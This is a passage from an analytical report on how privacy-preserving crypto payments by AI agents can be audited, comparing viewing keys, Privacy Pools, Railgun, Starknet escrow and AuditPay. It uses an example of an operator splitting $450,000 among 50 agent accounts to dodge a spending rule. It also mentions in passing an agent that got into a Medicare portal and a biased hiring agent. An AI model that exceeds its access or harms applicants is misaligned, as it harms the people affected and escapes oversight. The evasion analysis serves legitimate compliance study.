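A viewing key is good evidence about its own account. With earlier Zcash keys, someone could construct two full viewing keys that showed the same incoming payments but had different outgoing parts. Orchard's *Keys and addresses* explains that the newer design removed this problem. Aztec likewise required each address to have only one possible set of current keys.

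No such rule connects accounts to people. A bank opens an account for a named customer and keeps a file, so an authority can ask the bank what other accounts that customer has. Zcash users create accounts themselves, with software that can generate a spending key at random or derive a series of separate accounts from one secret seed. To someone without the right key, another account belonging to the same operator looks exactly like a stranger's. The completeness problem is that the operator can prove what an account did by handing over its key, but can't hand over anything that proves there are no other accounts.

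The operator could reduce the problem by running all 50 instances from one account with 50 addresses. One key would then reveal the whole $450,000. But each instance that could spend would have access to all the money, so a single faulty or hijacked one could lose it all. An honest operator therefore has a good reason to keep the accounts separate.

An auditor can sometimes find out that a key is missing. If the operator funded all 50 instances from one treasury account, that account's full viewing key would show 50 transfers of $9,000. The auditor could match 49 of them to the other keys and ask about the last one. Or the supplier might have invoices for $450,000 in the operator's name. Both checks need information from outside the 49 accounts, and the first works only if the auditor knows about the treasury account.

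### What stays private after disclosure

A user who hands over a viewing key also needs to know what will remain hidden from its new holder. *Privacy Coins Under Viewing Key Compromise* (Cinal, 2026) studies this for Zcash, Monero and Firo, a smaller privacy coin. Lawmakers tend to regard such coins as incompatible with accountability, and Cinal suggests that regulators who don't want to ban them may look for a compromise based on viewing keys.

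Cinal provides previously missing proofs that Zcash and Firo users keep some anonymity after they disclose their incoming viewing keys. These proofs support using the keys for limited purposes, such as letting a bookkeeper see a shop's takings. Cinal finds problems with Monero, whose view key was already the least useful to an auditor because it doesn't show spending.

Cinal also finds that malicious users of all three currencies can efficiently evade financial monitoring even after handing over every viewing key. A complete set of keys therefore lets an auditor reconstruct the activity of an operator who used the accounts normally, but doesn't guarantee effective monitoring of one who set out to deceive. This is a more serious objection than the completeness problem, because finding every missing key wouldn't resolve it.

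### Operators with something to lose

Defenders of viewing keys can reply that few audits rely on one kind of evidence. A company's auditors also start with the accounts its managers disclose. They ask for a written statement that the managers have provided all relevant records, and they check the books against bank confirmations and suppliers' invoices. Managers can hide an account too, but they risk prosecution if someone finds it.

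A licensed custodian that hands over viewing keys is in much the same position. The auditor knows who runs it, a regulator can withdraw its licence, and the auditor can check its balances against an independent figure, the total of its customers' claims. An operator that buys its coins through an exchange is also fairly easy to check. The exchange knows who the customer is and how much they bought, so an auditor can ask what happened to any money that the disclosed accounts don't explain. In these cases, the auditor already has a name and an approximate total, and the viewing keys add detail.

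Voluntary disclosure is a good answer for institutions that someone already supervises, but it doesn't help an overseer who sees suspicious activity and doesn't know which operator to ask. On a fully shielded ledger, the overseer may not even see anything suspicious, because the 1,000 payments stay hidden until somebody provides a key.

Ethereum IPTF counts the need for the user's cooperation as a benefit, listing among its scheme's guarantees that regulators can audit when the user cooperates but "cannot conduct ongoing surveillance". It advises against the scheme where the law requires constant access to all transactions, and mentions the travel rule and continuous monitoring for suspicious activity as possible conflicts. As a compromise, it suggests that users could keep the master key but commit in advance to grant access under defined conditions. Other designs encrypt viewing keys to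 an auditor beforehand, so the auditor doesn't need the user's cooperation later.

### Viewing keys in products for agents

Some companies already advertise these features for agents' payments. CROPS.cash offers developers software that pays each x402 request from a one-time address. The company says an operator can share a view key with its finance department, an auditor or a compliance team "for a specific period".

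If the operator in the licence example used these addresses, an auditor with the operator's view key could presumably link the 1,000 payments, while the public could not link them by address. The auditor would still have to trust the operator's claim that no other key existed.

TACEO's product, Merces, instead encrypts x402 payment amounts and account balances. TACEO announced in May 2026 that selective disclosure is built in. Its technical description says that the agent's or user's own software holds the spending key, and that the system is running on Base Sepolia, a test version of the Base blockchain.

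Card companies have adopted some of the same terms. Mastercard says that Verifiable Intent, its system for agents' purchases, uses selective disclosure so that the parties to a dispute see only the transaction details they need. This differs from a viewing key because Mastercard's network still authorises each purchase, so users can limit what other parties learn about a payment but can't hide it from the network.

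## The case for proving compliance without revealing transactions

An auditor checking whether an operator spent more than $10,000 last week doesn't need the names of its suppliers, but a viewing key reveals them anyway. Supporters of zero-knowledge compliance want to give the auditor only the answer. The operator's software would prove that its transactions obeyed a rule, such as a spending limit, and the auditor would check the proof without seeing the transactions.

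The best-known design is Privacy Pools, which Buterin, Illum and colleagues describe in *Blockchain privacy and regulatory compliance* (2024). They were responding to a problem with Tornado Cash, a mixer that the US Treasury had sanctioned. Its honest users had no good way to distance themselves from the thieves who also used it. Tornado Cash had a tool for proving exactly which deposit a withdrawal came from, but users had to trust an intermediary with that information, and few did. Buterin and colleagues argue that a broader claim is often enough, such as "my money came from one of these 800 deposits" or "my money came from none of those".

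### Two lists and one secret

A user of Privacy Pools deposits coins in a smart contract from one address and later withdraws them to another. Anyone can see the deposit and the withdrawal, but not which deposit paid for which withdrawal. To make this work, the user's software picks a secret number, s, and computes two hashes from it:

deposit ID = hash(s + 1)

nullifier = hash(s + 2)

The deposit ID goes on a public list when the user deposits. The nullifier becomes public when the user withdraws, so the contract can refuse a second withdrawal of the same coins. Only someone who knows s can tell which nullifier belongs to which ID.

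The contract doesn't have to handle the whole list each time. Software hashes neighbouring IDs in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains, called the root. Someone who knows the root can check that an ID is on a list of a million with about 20 further hashes, one for each round of pairing.

In an ordinary mixer, the user proves in zero knowledge that the nullifier and some ID on the full list come from the same secret. Privacy Pools adds a second, shorter list, the association set. The user proves that the same ID is on both lists, without revealing it. If the association set contains 800 deposits that somebody has checked for stolen money, the public learns that the withdrawal came from one of those 800.

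### Five deposits, one of them stolen

Suppose Alice, Bob, Carl, David and Eve each deposit $1,000, and all five deposits are on the approved list. Alice and Eve withdraw in the first week, and each proves that the money came from one of the five deposits. In the second week, investigators discover that Eve had deposited stolen money. Whoever keeps the list publishes a new version without Eve's deposit, which Bob, Carl and David use to withdraw.

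Three of the four clean deposits now account for the three later withdrawals. One of the two earlier withdrawals must therefore be the thief's and the other honest, but the public can't tell which is which. If Alice has kept her secret, she can show that hers is the honest one. Her software can use the secret to make a new proof about her old withdrawal against the new list, but Eve can't make such a proof about hers.

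| Withdrawal | Possible sources in the first week | After the later withdrawals | After Alice's new proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's | Any of the five deposits | A clean deposit or the stolen one | One of the four clean deposits |
| Eve's | Any of the five deposits | A clean deposit or the stolen one | The stolen deposit |
| Bob's, Carl's and David's | Not yet made | One of the four clean deposits | One of the four clean deposits |

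Investigators can now follow the stolen money from the address that received it. The other four users keep most of their privacy, since there are 24 ways to match their withdrawals with their deposits.

Buterin and colleagues give an easier version in which everyone knows about the theft from the start, so the honest users leave Eve out of their first proofs and never have to do anything else. If the theft comes to light later, Alice has to make a new proof. If she has lost her secret or doesn't hear about the new list, her money looks as suspicious as Eve's. If she keeps the secret, anyone who steals it can find out which deposit was hers. The proofs also identify only a withdrawal, so Eve may have spent the money by the second week without anyone learning her name.

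### Who decides which deposits are clean

Few users would want to investigate other people's deposits, so Buterin and colleagues expect them to rely on association set providers, which compile the lists. A provider might wait, say, seven days and then add every deposit it hasn't connected to a theft or a sanctions list. Or it might have an AI system score each deposit for risk and add those that score below some threshold.

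A good list is accurate, so that shops and exchanges accept money proved to come from deposits on it; stable, so that users rarely have to redo their proofs; and large, because users can hide only among the deposits on it. These aims conflict, since a provider that admits more deposits will probably admit more bad ones and have to remove them later. Providers in different countries will also disagree about which deposits are bad. Beal and Fisch, who have proposed a related design, expect lists to vary by jurisdiction and change over time. A user who has to meet two countries' requirements can prove that a deposit is on both countries' lists, but then has fewer deposits to hide among.

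Soleimani, one of the paper's five authors and a developer of Privacy Pools, called the product "privacy for the good guys" in The Block's *0xbow unveils ‘Privacy Pools,’ a new blockchain privacy tool*, though one company decides who the good guys are in the version that people can use.

### Privacy Pools since its launch

That company, 0xbow, launched Privacy Pools on Ethereum in March 2025. According to DefiLlama, which tracks money held in blockchain programs, the pools held $33,464 at the end of that month, $2.67 million at the end of the year, and about $9.2 million on 4 December 2026. L2BEAT's *Privacy Pools*, an independent review, counts 7,830 deposits on Ethereum, worth $29.78 million in total. The system works and people use it, but it has handled very few deposits compared with the 138 million x402 payments on Base, and these figures don't show whether any depositors were agents.

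0xbow screens each depositing address and usually approves the deposit within hours. Every private withdrawal must use 0xbow's latest list of approved deposits, so the company can revoke its approval while the money is in the pool. The owner of an unapproved deposit can still withdraw it, but only publicly and only to the address it came from.

*Privacy in Public*, an analysis by Envio, which sells software for reading blockchains, counted 5,180 deposits, 5,630 private withdrawals and 440 public exits on four blockchains. The public exits are weak evidence that the screening works, although Envio takes them as a sign that it does. A depositor can leave publicly at any time and for any reason. The count also doesn't show how many deposits 0xbow turned down or how many of those were criminal.

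Two events on 11 March 2026 are better evidence of how much power the list gives 0xbow. L2BEAT reports that 0xbow posted a list that included no deposits, so nobody could withdraw privately for two hours. The same day, 0xbow removed every deposit of the stablecoin fxUSD from the list for 13 days. L2BEAT gives no reason for either event. During the 13 days, the owners of the fxUSD could have withdrawn it publicly, but they couldn't prove that it was clean, whatever its history.

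Buterin and colleagues opposed systems in which a central service could reject deposits. Privacy Pools lets anyone deposit, but the difference may matter little to a user who needs 0xbow's approval to withdraw privately.

### Railgun and two thefts

Railgun is a larger shielded pool on Ethereum. L2BEAT's *Railgun* lists 69,300 deposits worth $2.48 billion since the pool began, and about $110 million held there now. Users can pay each other inside the pool, so a proof about where money came from has to remain valid through several changes of owner.

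RAILGUN's *Private Proofs of Innocence* explains how the project handles this. A list provider publishes a list of bad transactions and addresses. After someone deposits, the money has to wait for an hour, during which it can only go back to the address it came from. The user's software then proves that the deposit isn't on the list. If Alice deposits 100 USDC and pays it to Bob inside the pool, Bob inherits the proof. When Bob withdraws the money to Carl, Carl can see that it has a valid proof but not that it came from Alice or Bob. Anyone may publish a list, though some wallets require a default one, which relies on sanctions data from Chainalysis. (Illum, the second author of the Privacy Pools paper, worked there.)

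DL News' *Crypto privacy software refuses money stolen in $9.5m hack* describes what it calls perhaps the first real-world victory for this technology. A thief took about $9.5 million from zkLend, a lending service, moved it to Ethereum and tried to send it through Railgun, which refused it. Alan Scott, a Railgun co-founder, said that in such cases the thief can only send the money back to the original address.

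Railgun's check failed its next test, after thieves took more than $36 million from the South Korean exchange Upbit in November 2025. Vasileva reports in *Upbit hacker slips through Railgun checks to mix stolen funds* that a wallet linked to the theft passed the check and put 410 ether through Railgun's pool. The wallet dated from just hours after the hack, and Railgun's data did not include it yet.

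As far as these reports show, the proofs worked correctly both times. The zkLend address was on the list and the Upbit address wasn't, so the zkLend thief failed the check, while the Upbit thief passed by truthfully proving that the money was absent from a list that should have included it. Railgun's one-hour wait is meant to give providers time to catch up, but a longer wait would inconvenience every honest user. Railgun says each deposit needs only one proof while the money stays in the pool, so discovering a theft a week later may be too late, whereas 0xbow would at least check the deposit again at withdrawal. L2BEAT says Railgun's screening happens outside the blockchain and doesn't bind every transaction.

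### Proofs about identity and limits

Association sets can do more than exclude stolen money. Buterin and colleagues suggest that a group of banks could compile a list of their own customers' deposits. Anyone who withdrew against that list would prove that one of the banks had checked their identity, without revealing which customer they were. A supplier could then accept an agent's payment knowing that one of the banks had the operator's name on file, without having to store the operator's documents itself.

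Another list that Buterin and colleagues describe, "$N per month per person", is meant to prevent structuring by limiting how much each person can add in a month. A deposit joins the list only if it is below a fixed amount and the depositor proves that they hold a token issued to one real person, perhaps by a national identity system. The software also publishes a nullifier computed from the person's identity and the current month. If the same person tries to add a second deposit that month, the nullifier repeats and the contract rejects the deposit. The nullifier changes the next month, so nobody can connect the person's deposits across months. The contract can enforce these rules without a company approving anyone.

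If such a list were applied weekly to the licence example, the 50 instances would count as one operator, provided somebody issued each operator exactly one token. Ensuring this is harder for organisations than for people, because a company can set up subsidiaries. The list also limits deposits but not spending, so an operator could add $9,900 a week for a year and spend all of it in one week without the overseer seeing anything wrong.

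Both ideas are still proposals. In practice, 0xbow and Railgun screen for where money came from, and the operator in the example could pass that screening with all $450,000 because the money isn't stolen. If the operator used a pool to fund its 50 wallets, the public record would also no longer show the shared source of funds that Ling and colleagues used to group wallets.

### Adding up payments that nobody can see

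The $10,000 rule needs a proof about a total, which is hard to provide when the operator's payments are unlinkable. Suppose the operator has to prove that it spent less than $10,000 last week. As with Zcash's payment disclosures, it can choose which payments to include, so it can pick 22 and truthfully prove a total of $9,900. It could cover all 1,000 payments with 46 such proofs, and nothing in them would show that the batches had the same owner.

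An overseer can be sure that an operator hasn't left out a payment only if the system ties every payment to one hidden account or credential. *Protocol-Embedded Compliance for Privacy-Preserving, Non-Custodial Digital Payments* (De Simone, Goodell and Samakovitis, 2026) summarises some systems of this kind. In PRCash, a payer holds a certificate from a regulator and keeps proofs of earlier spending, which the system uses to enforce a limit. UTT gives each payer a budget for anonymous payments. In Platypus, the owners of hidden accounts keep the accounts' secrets and records. The hidden counters in anonymous credentials work on a similar principle.

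A running total in one of these accounts could show an overseer that an operator had passed $10,000 without revealing what it bought. But someone must ensure that each operator has only one account. Otherwise, an operator could spread $450,000 across 50 accounts and correctly prove that each had spent only $9,000. De Simone and colleagues object that when users have to keep records connecting their payments, someone can later demand those records and use them to coerce the user. An operator whose software can prove last week's total could therefore be forced to reveal last week's payments.

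### Compliance attached to the coin

De Simone and colleagues, whose paper appeared in August 2026, want to avoid such records altogether. In their design, users hold digital coins on their own devices, and each coin carries evidence that its past transfers complied with the rules. A $450 payment to the licence supplier would go roughly like this:

- The supplier's software drafts a change of ownership for the coin and sends it to a compliance attestation service, which a regulator has authorised.
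- The service checks the draft against a particular version of the rules and returns a signature, which the supplier adds to the draft.
- The agent signs a hash of the completed draft and hands over the coin.
- A notary service records a hash of the transfer, which later proves that it took place. The notary never sees the contents.

When the supplier takes the coin to a bank, the bank can check that every required signature is there. If one is missing, the bank may hold the money until somebody resolves the problem.

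Because these signatures aren't zero-knowledge proofs, an auditor who verifies one learns that an approved service examined the transfer and was satisfied, but has to trust the service's check. But the service sees only the supplier's credential and the payment's amount and category. It learns nothing about the payer, because the supplier contacts it before the agent takes part.

That protects the operator from the service but also makes the $10,000 rule unenforceable there. The service could refuse a single payment that was too large, and could presumably notice that one supplier had asked for 1,000 signatures in a week, for $450,000. But it couldn't tell whether the supplier had one customer or hundreds. The operator's bank would know more, because the operator has to withdraw the coins from an account, but it wouldn't know when or where the agents spent them.

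De Simone and colleagues present a reference architecture and a set of protocol rules, not a payment system in use. They aim to replace a "forensic" approach, in which investigators reconstruct what happened from records, with one that enforces the rules at the time of payment. An overseer who knows the rules in advance might well prefer this, but it is less helpful when investigators are looking for something the rules don't cover.

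### Compliance checks for agents' payments

*Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) proposes a framework called TIVA that applies similar ideas to AI agents. A user signs an instruction such as "buy up to three of this item at $100 each from this seller", and a smart contract that controls the money pays only if the agent's request fits the instruction. The agent can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has a signed instruction and that the price is within the limit, without revealing the limit.

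In one of Acharya's examples, outsiders can see that an agent paid $50 to a service but can't see the agent's spending cap. TIVA therefore hides the rule and may leave the payment visible, which is roughly the opposite of what an operator with commercial secrets would want. It can also enforce a daily cap, because the contract identifies the agent making each request and tracks its spending that day. The cap protects users from their agents, but the user chooses it, so an operator who wants to spend $450,000 can set it high enough to do so. Acharya assesses the framework's security by reasoning through possible attacks and leaves a prototype to future work.

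*Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* (See and Tan, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a buyer's agent signs an x402-style payment authorisation. A second agent, responsible for compliance, submits it to a smart contract that checks sanctions and the source of the money. The contract returns pass, fail or pending, and records the result on the blockchain. See and Tan work for two Singaporean public bodies, the Monetary Authority of Singapore and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, but write in a personal capacity.

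See and Tan published the code and demonstrated two cases. In the first, the payment passes and settles at once. In the second, the payment is large enough to require evidence of where the money came from, so the compliance agent proposes paying one part immediately and locking up the rest until the buyer provides the evidence. They give no figures for speed, cost or errors, so the demonstration shows that the steps work together, but not how well they would handle millions of payments.

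The demonstration also hides little, because the results are on the blockchain and the evidence about the source of the money is linked to the buyer's identity. It checks payments one at a time, so if $450 is below the threshold for extra evidence, all 1,000 licence payments would pass. The designs made for agents therefore conceal the least, while Privacy Pools and Railgun conceal more but check only whether money is tainted.

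### Questions that come later

Much of what overseers of agents worry about does not involve tainted money. The agent that got into the Medicare portal did not steal any coins, and a company with a biased hiring agent would pay for the agent out of ordinary revenue. Designers could write proofs for other rules, but only after someone had thought of those rules. Ling and colleagues, for example, could not have used proofs that each x402 payment had a clean source to measure how much of the money moved in circular payments.

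Supporters can reply that much of compliance consists of fixed questions, such as whether a name is on a sanctions list or whether a payment exceeds a threshold. Collecting everyone's transactions is an expensive and risky way to answer these yes-or-no questions. "You shouldn't have to choose between privacy and compliance," an 0xbow executive said in The Block's *0xbow raises $3.5 million seed round for Ethereum Foundation-backed Privacy Pools project*.

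Users can also answer some new questions later. A bank that wants to know exactly where a withdrawal came from can ask for a proof against a list containing only the customer's own deposit. The bank then knows as much as if the customer had never used the pool. Buterin and colleagues also describe how to make such a proof useless to anyone else. The customer proves that at least one of three statements is true: the withdrawal came from this deposit, the bank made the proof, or the proof is more than ten seconds old. The bank gets the proof within ten seconds and knows it didn't make the proof itself, so it can conclude that the first statement is true, but someone who obtains a leaked copy can't. A viewing key doesn't give its owner this protection against leaks.

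But the user still has to cooperate. Buterin and colleagues imagine an investigation that narrows the source of some coins to a small group. The innocent members then prove they weren't involved, leaving only the culprit. Buterin and colleagues accept that if many members sympathised with the culprit, they might all refuse. The method also puts pressure on people who have done nothing wrong, since each proof that clears one member makes the rest easier to identify. If every other user of a pool revealed which deposit was theirs, the last one would lose all privacy without agreeing to it.

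The complaint about bad lists also applies to public ledgers, where the commercial screening tools that exchanges already use can miss a wallet that nobody has yet linked to a theft. Someone who distrusts one provider's list can ask for a proof against another provider's list. Mistakes are harder to correct in a pool, though, because investigators who identify a stolen coin a day late can't follow it as they could on a public ledger. They have to hope that enough honest users come forward to prove their innocence.

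Buterin and colleagues oppose letting the police or a screening company see the hidden links. They argue that even an institution that deserves complete trust today may change, come under political pressure or be breached, and that special access would make it a more attractive target. Privacy Pools gives nobody such access, but L2BEAT points out that 0xbow could publish a list containing only one user's deposit. If that user then withdrew without checking the size of the list, everyone would know where the money came from.

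## The case for disclosure keys held in escrow

Buterin and colleagues would give nobody special access to hidden payments. Other designers think an investigation can't depend on the suspect's help. Their systems use escrowed disclosure, in which payments are hidden from the public but every user first gives an auditor the means to reveal them. The auditor can open a named suspect's records when the law allows it, and should leave everyone else's closed.

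Starknet's developers, whose network processes transactions in bulk and records the results on Ethereum, argue that if users can choose whether to share a viewing key, a single refusal leaves a regulator with no compliance at all. They also object that a proof that money is clean doesn't help if nobody has flagged the thief's address yet, as happened when the Upbit thief used Railgun.

The point about refusals is too strong for licensed custodians but fair for operators who have broken a rule, whom investigators most want to examine.

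### Trustees for electronic cash

The idea dates from the 1990s. Chaum's blind signatures allowed electronic cash that a bank couldn't trace, and in 1992 von Solms and Naccache pointed out that a blackmailer could use it to collect a ransom in coins that nobody would recognise. *Fair Blind Signatures* (Stadler, Piveteau and Camenisch, 1995) proposed signatures that stay blind unless a judge intervenes.

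The judge can help the bank match a suspicious withdrawal to the coin the customer received, so that shops can look out for that coin. This would help to catch the blackmailer. The judge can also match a spent coin to its withdrawal, and therefore to the customer, which would help to trace laundered money.

In one scheme, the customer's software might prepare 40 sealed versions of a coin. Each contains the reference number of the withdrawal, encrypted so that only the judge can read it. The bank picks 20 at random, makes the customer open them, and checks the reference numbers. If they are correct, the bank signs the other 20 together without seeing inside. To get a coin that the judge couldn't trace, a customer would have to falsify the reference numbers in exactly the 20 that the bank leaves sealed. The chance of guessing which 20 is about one in 138 billion.

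Stadler and colleagues admitted that this took too much data to be practical. They also had no defence against a blackmailer who forced the bank to sign in the old, fully blind way. In another of their schemes, customers had to register with the judge again for every signature they wanted to keep unlinkable. *Digital Payment Systems with Passive Anonymity-Revoking Trustees* (Camenisch, Maurer and Stadler, 1996) removed that requirement. Its trustees act only when there is a justified suspicion, and take no part in payments or in opening accounts.

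Some people had argued that untraceable payments would do no harm if they were small. Stadler and colleagues replied, thirty years before x402, that software could move huge amounts by automatically making many small payments. The 1,000 payments of $450 fit that description fairly well. The judge in their scheme would have struggled with that case, because the judge needs a suspicious coin or withdrawal to start from.

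The 2025 survey *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Privacy-Preserving Digital Payment Systems* observes that auditable systems differ in what an auditor can examine, when the auditor can examine it, and whom users have to trust. Two designs from 2026 differ greatly on these points.

### Depositing a key on Starknet

Goldberg, Dotan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Compliant Privacy on Starknet*, describe a shielded pool that is now in use under the name STRK20. They work for StarkWare, the company that developed Starknet. If an agent paid the licence supplier through this pool, the payment would have four stages:

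- Registration: the agent's software creates a viewing key, encrypts a copy so that only the auditor can open it, and stores the encrypted copy on the public ledger. It also supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the copy is genuine.
- Deposit: the agent pays money into the pool from a public address, which the system screens for links to crime.
- Payment: the agent's software opens an encrypted channel to the supplier and sends a note worth $450 through it. Outsiders see a nullifier when someone spends a note, but not the sender, the recipient or the amount.
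- Withdrawal: when the supplier takes money out, the ledger records the supplier's address in a form that only the auditor can decrypt.

A wallet can't use the pool unless it provides the proof at registration. Without that proof, a user could deposit a meaningless string, and nobody would notice until an investigator tried to use it. According to Starknet's *Encryption and keys*, each user registers a viewing key once and can't replace it.

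When the auditor receives a lawful request about a user, it decrypts that user's viewing key. According to Starknet's documentation, the auditor can then see who paid the user, whom the user paid, and how much. A Zcash viewing key, by contrast, doesn't identify the senders. Starknet's auditor can also follow a deposit forward to the notes or withdrawals it became, or follow a withdrawal back towards the deposits behind it. Other users' keys stay encrypted, but to follow the money beyond the people who dealt directly with the user, the auditor would presumably have to decrypt their keys too.

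StarkWare's *Formal Verification of the STRK20 Privacy Pool* (2026) presents computer-checked proofs of more than 230 theorems about the pool's rules. Among other things, they establish that the auditor's key can retrieve every note, so users can't opt out of disclosure while following the pool's rules. The announcement lists no theorem about when the auditor may use the key.

### The company with the master key

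That decision belongs to Financial Privacy Inc (FPI), a company founded by the team behind the cryptography firm QEDIT. FPI keeps the master key in two secure enclaves, sealed areas of computer hardware that should hide their contents even from the machine's owner.

FPI also reviews the requests. Starknet defines a lawful request as a request, order or demand that a court, regulator, law-enforcement agency or other government body makes through an official channel and within its jurisdiction and powers. Somebody also has to verify the legal basis. The definition doesn't require a judge's approval, so a regulator's letter could be enough if the law allows the regulator to send one.

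Once FPI accepts a request, it should release only what the request covers. If the police ask about a transfer to one person during a certain week, the enclave re-encrypts that transfer for the police and keeps the rest of the account hidden. This reveals much less than handing over a Zcash viewing key.

The Starknet paper suggests dividing the auditor's key so that no single party can decrypt a user's records. In the deployed system, one company runs the enclaves, and the division applies to the backups. Using the first backup requires approval from three of four signatories, two from StarkWare and two from FPI, so neither company can use it alone. Using the second requires approval from seven of the twelve members of the Starknet Security Council. The backups protect against losing the key, but each one also adds another way to obtain it.

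OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that checks blockchain code for security flaws, reviewed the pool's contract in March and found 11 problems, none of critical or high severity. The two of medium severity both concerned the auditor's key. If an administrator had entered a malformed key by mistake, nobody could have registered or withdrawn money until someone corrected it. And if a new auditor had taken over with a new key, it couldn't have read any payments, past or future, of users who had registered earlier. StarkWare has dealt with both problems, but the first shows that a mandatory disclosure system can lock up the money of people nobody is investigating.

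### AuditPay's limited watchlist

On Starknet, the mathematics doesn't limit how many accounts the auditor opens. *AuditPay* (Tovey, Gilad and Zohar, 2026), accepted for the computer-security conference CCS 2026, proposes a mixer with such a limit. The auditor can monitor up to a fixed number of addresses in each period, such as an hour or a day, and users can't find out which ones.

For each period, the auditor has an audit key with the chosen addresses concealed in it. A user's software encrypts the details of each payment under that key and proves in zero knowledge that it has done so correctly. The auditor can decrypt the details only if the payment goes to one of the chosen addresses. The system can instead select payments by sender.

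Software can apply a list it can't read, for example by using homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. In a related family of designs called *privacy-preserving blueprints*, an auditor publishes an encoding of a secret, such as a watchlist, and users apply that encoding to their own data. *Succinctly Verifiable Computation over Additively Homomorphically Encrypted Data* aims to make these blueprints practical.

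The principle works with small numbers. Suppose again that we keep only the remainder after division by 97, and that the auditor is watching address 30. The auditor publishes the 30 in encrypted form. The user's software picks a random number and computes, without decrypting anything,

result = random number × (recipient's address − 30) + payment details

Suppose the payment details are 45 and the random number is 8. If the user pays address 30, the result is 8 × 0 + 45 = 45, and the auditor decrypts it and reads the details. If the user pays address 31, the result is 8 × 1 + 45 = 53. The auditor learns nothing about the details from this, because any other details would also have given 53 with some random number.

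The auditor could watch addresses 30 and 52 with a formula containing (address − 30) × (address − 52), which is zero for both. A formula with 100 such brackets is zero for at most 100 addresses, so its length limits the size of the watchlist. The auditor also has to prove that the formula isn't zero for every address. AuditPay encodes its audit key differently, but the encoding is also meant to let the public check the number of targets without seeing who they are.

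Tovey and colleagues built AuditPay on Ethereum and describe the additional computing and network fees as modest. They also say it introduces no new trust assumptions. Nobody has to trust the auditor to respect the limit or rely on suspects to hand over their keys. But someone still has to set the limit, and the auditor still chooses the targets. The cryptography works equally well whether a watched address belongs to a money launderer or a journalist, and the public can't tell which because the list is secret.

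### A known suspect and an unknown one

Suppose the operator in the licence example uses Starknet's pool, with a separate account for each of the 50 instances. A former employee reports the operator to the authorities and names one account. FPI accepts the authorities' request and opens that account. The authorities find 20 payments to the supplier, totaling $9,000.

They then make a second request, about payments to the supplier. The supplier's viewing key shows that 50 accounts each made 20 payments of $450. The accounts' deposits came from public addresses, which may lead back to a single exchange that knows who its customer is. Escrow improves on voluntary disclosure because the operator can't prevent any of this by refusing to help or by leaving out the fiftieth key.

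Without the employee, the authorities would have had no account to ask about, because the 1,000 payments would look like everyone else's. Somebody could use FPI's master key to open every account in the pool and search for suspicious patterns, but this would be the mass surveillance that the system is supposed to avoid. Even then, the search would find 50 separate accounts that had each spent $9,000, because registration ties a viewing key to an account, not to a person or company.

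AuditPay would make the search harder still. An auditer who already suspected the supplier could follow all the payments the supplier received by using one place on the watchlist. To follow the operator's payments, the auditor would have to know all 50 of its addresses and use a place for each. If the mixer had 100,000 active addresses and the auditor picked 100 at random every day, the chance of including at least one of the operator's would be about 5% a day, or 30% over the week. Picking one would reveal about three payments of $450 from one instance, which would give the auditor little reason to look further.

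The two designs also differ in how much past activity they expose. A Starknet viewing key reveals an account's entire history. AuditPay's software encrypts each payment under the audit key for that period, so if an address wasn't on the watchlist last week, last week's payments should stay unreadable even if its owner comes under suspicion today.

In both cases the lead has to come from elsewhere, such as a victim, a supplier's accounts or a bank's report of suspicious activity. Fraud often has a victim who complains, but the company with the biased hiring agent might never become a named target, because each applicant sees only one rejection.

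### An allowance for anonymous payments

Some designers would let the system produce the lead. In UTT, a payer who exceeds the budget for anonymous payments either loses privacy or needs the auditor to intervene, according to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Privacy-Preserving Digital Payment Systems*. Pablo Kogan of QEDIT discussed a daily allowance of this kind in a talk summarised by ZKProof, which promotes standards for zero-knowledge proofs. Small payments would stay private, as with cash, and an auditor could examine larger ones, as with bank transfers.

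This suits the $10,000 rule. If the operator had an allowance of $10,000 a week, the first 22 of its 1,000 payments would be anonymous, and an auditor could examine the rest without first suspecting anyone. But if each instance had its own allowance, all 1,000 would be anonymous.

### Splitting a key among several holders

The usual safeguard against an auditor abusing its key is threshold custody. Several parties each hold only a share of the key, and a set number of them must agree before anyone can decrypt a record.

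The geometry is the same as in Crapis and Buterin's penalty for using a ticket twice, where two points on a line reveal a secret. Suppose the key is 42, and we are still doing arithmetic with remainders after division by 97. We draw a line that starts at a height of 42 and rises by 13 with each step. The first holder gets the height after one step, 55, the second gets 68, and the third gets 81. Any two holders can work out the line and follow it back to 42, but a single holder can't rule out any key. To require seven holders instead of two, we replace the line with a curve that takes seven points to determine.

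Each holder can use their share of the key to do part of the decryption, and the combined parts reveal one record while the key stays secret. The holders don't have to assemble a complete key that someone could steal.

Ethereum IPTF describes a disclosure procedure that a financial institution could build around threshold custody. A regulator submits a request that names the account, the financial instrument and the dates. Software checks the request against the regulator's legal mandate and the institution's compliance approvals, and logs the decision. The regulator then receives a viewing key that works for, say, 24 hours, or gets the answer as a zero-knowledge proof that doesn't reveal the underlying records. A hash of the log entry goes on a public register, so an auditor can later check that the disclosure matched the approval.

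IPTF also lists what could go wrong. Enough dishonest holders acting together could leak keys or forge answers, a bug could make the software interpret a mandate too broadly, and the institution could deny a disclosure afterwards if someone can rewrite the log. IPTF recommends the arrangement mainly for dealings between institutions, where both sides have lawyers and audit duties. It thinks ordinary users should control disclosure themselves where possible.

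Requiring more holders to agree makes the keys harder to abuse but investigations easier to block. If seven of twelve must agree, seven dishonest holders can open anything, and six who lose their shares or refuse to cooperate can block every investigation. The holders also need to be independent. Threshold custody protects well against one corrupt employee or one hacked computer, but if all twelve holders live in the same country, its government could pass a law that compels them all.

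### The Clipper chip

The best-known attempt at escrow began in 1993, when the US government proposed the Clipper chip for encrypting telephone calls. Each chip had its own key. The government would use the simplest form of threshold custody, splitting the key in two and giving the halves to two agencies. Investigators with legal authority could get both halves.

In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users of the Clipper chip could keep its encryption and disable the escrow. Hardly anyone wanted to buy a telephone to which the government held a key, and the government eventually abandoned the chip. Blaze and colleagues wrote about the risks of key escrow in 1997, and many of them did so again when governments revived the idea. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2015), a report by 15 security experts, opposed laws that would guarantee governments access to all data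 and communications.

They made three main technical objections. Well-designed services delete keys after use so that a thief who breaks in later can't read old messages, but guaranteed access would require someone to keep the keys. Guaranteed access would also make systems more complicated, and complicated systems have more flaws. Finally, whoever held the keys would become a very attractive target.

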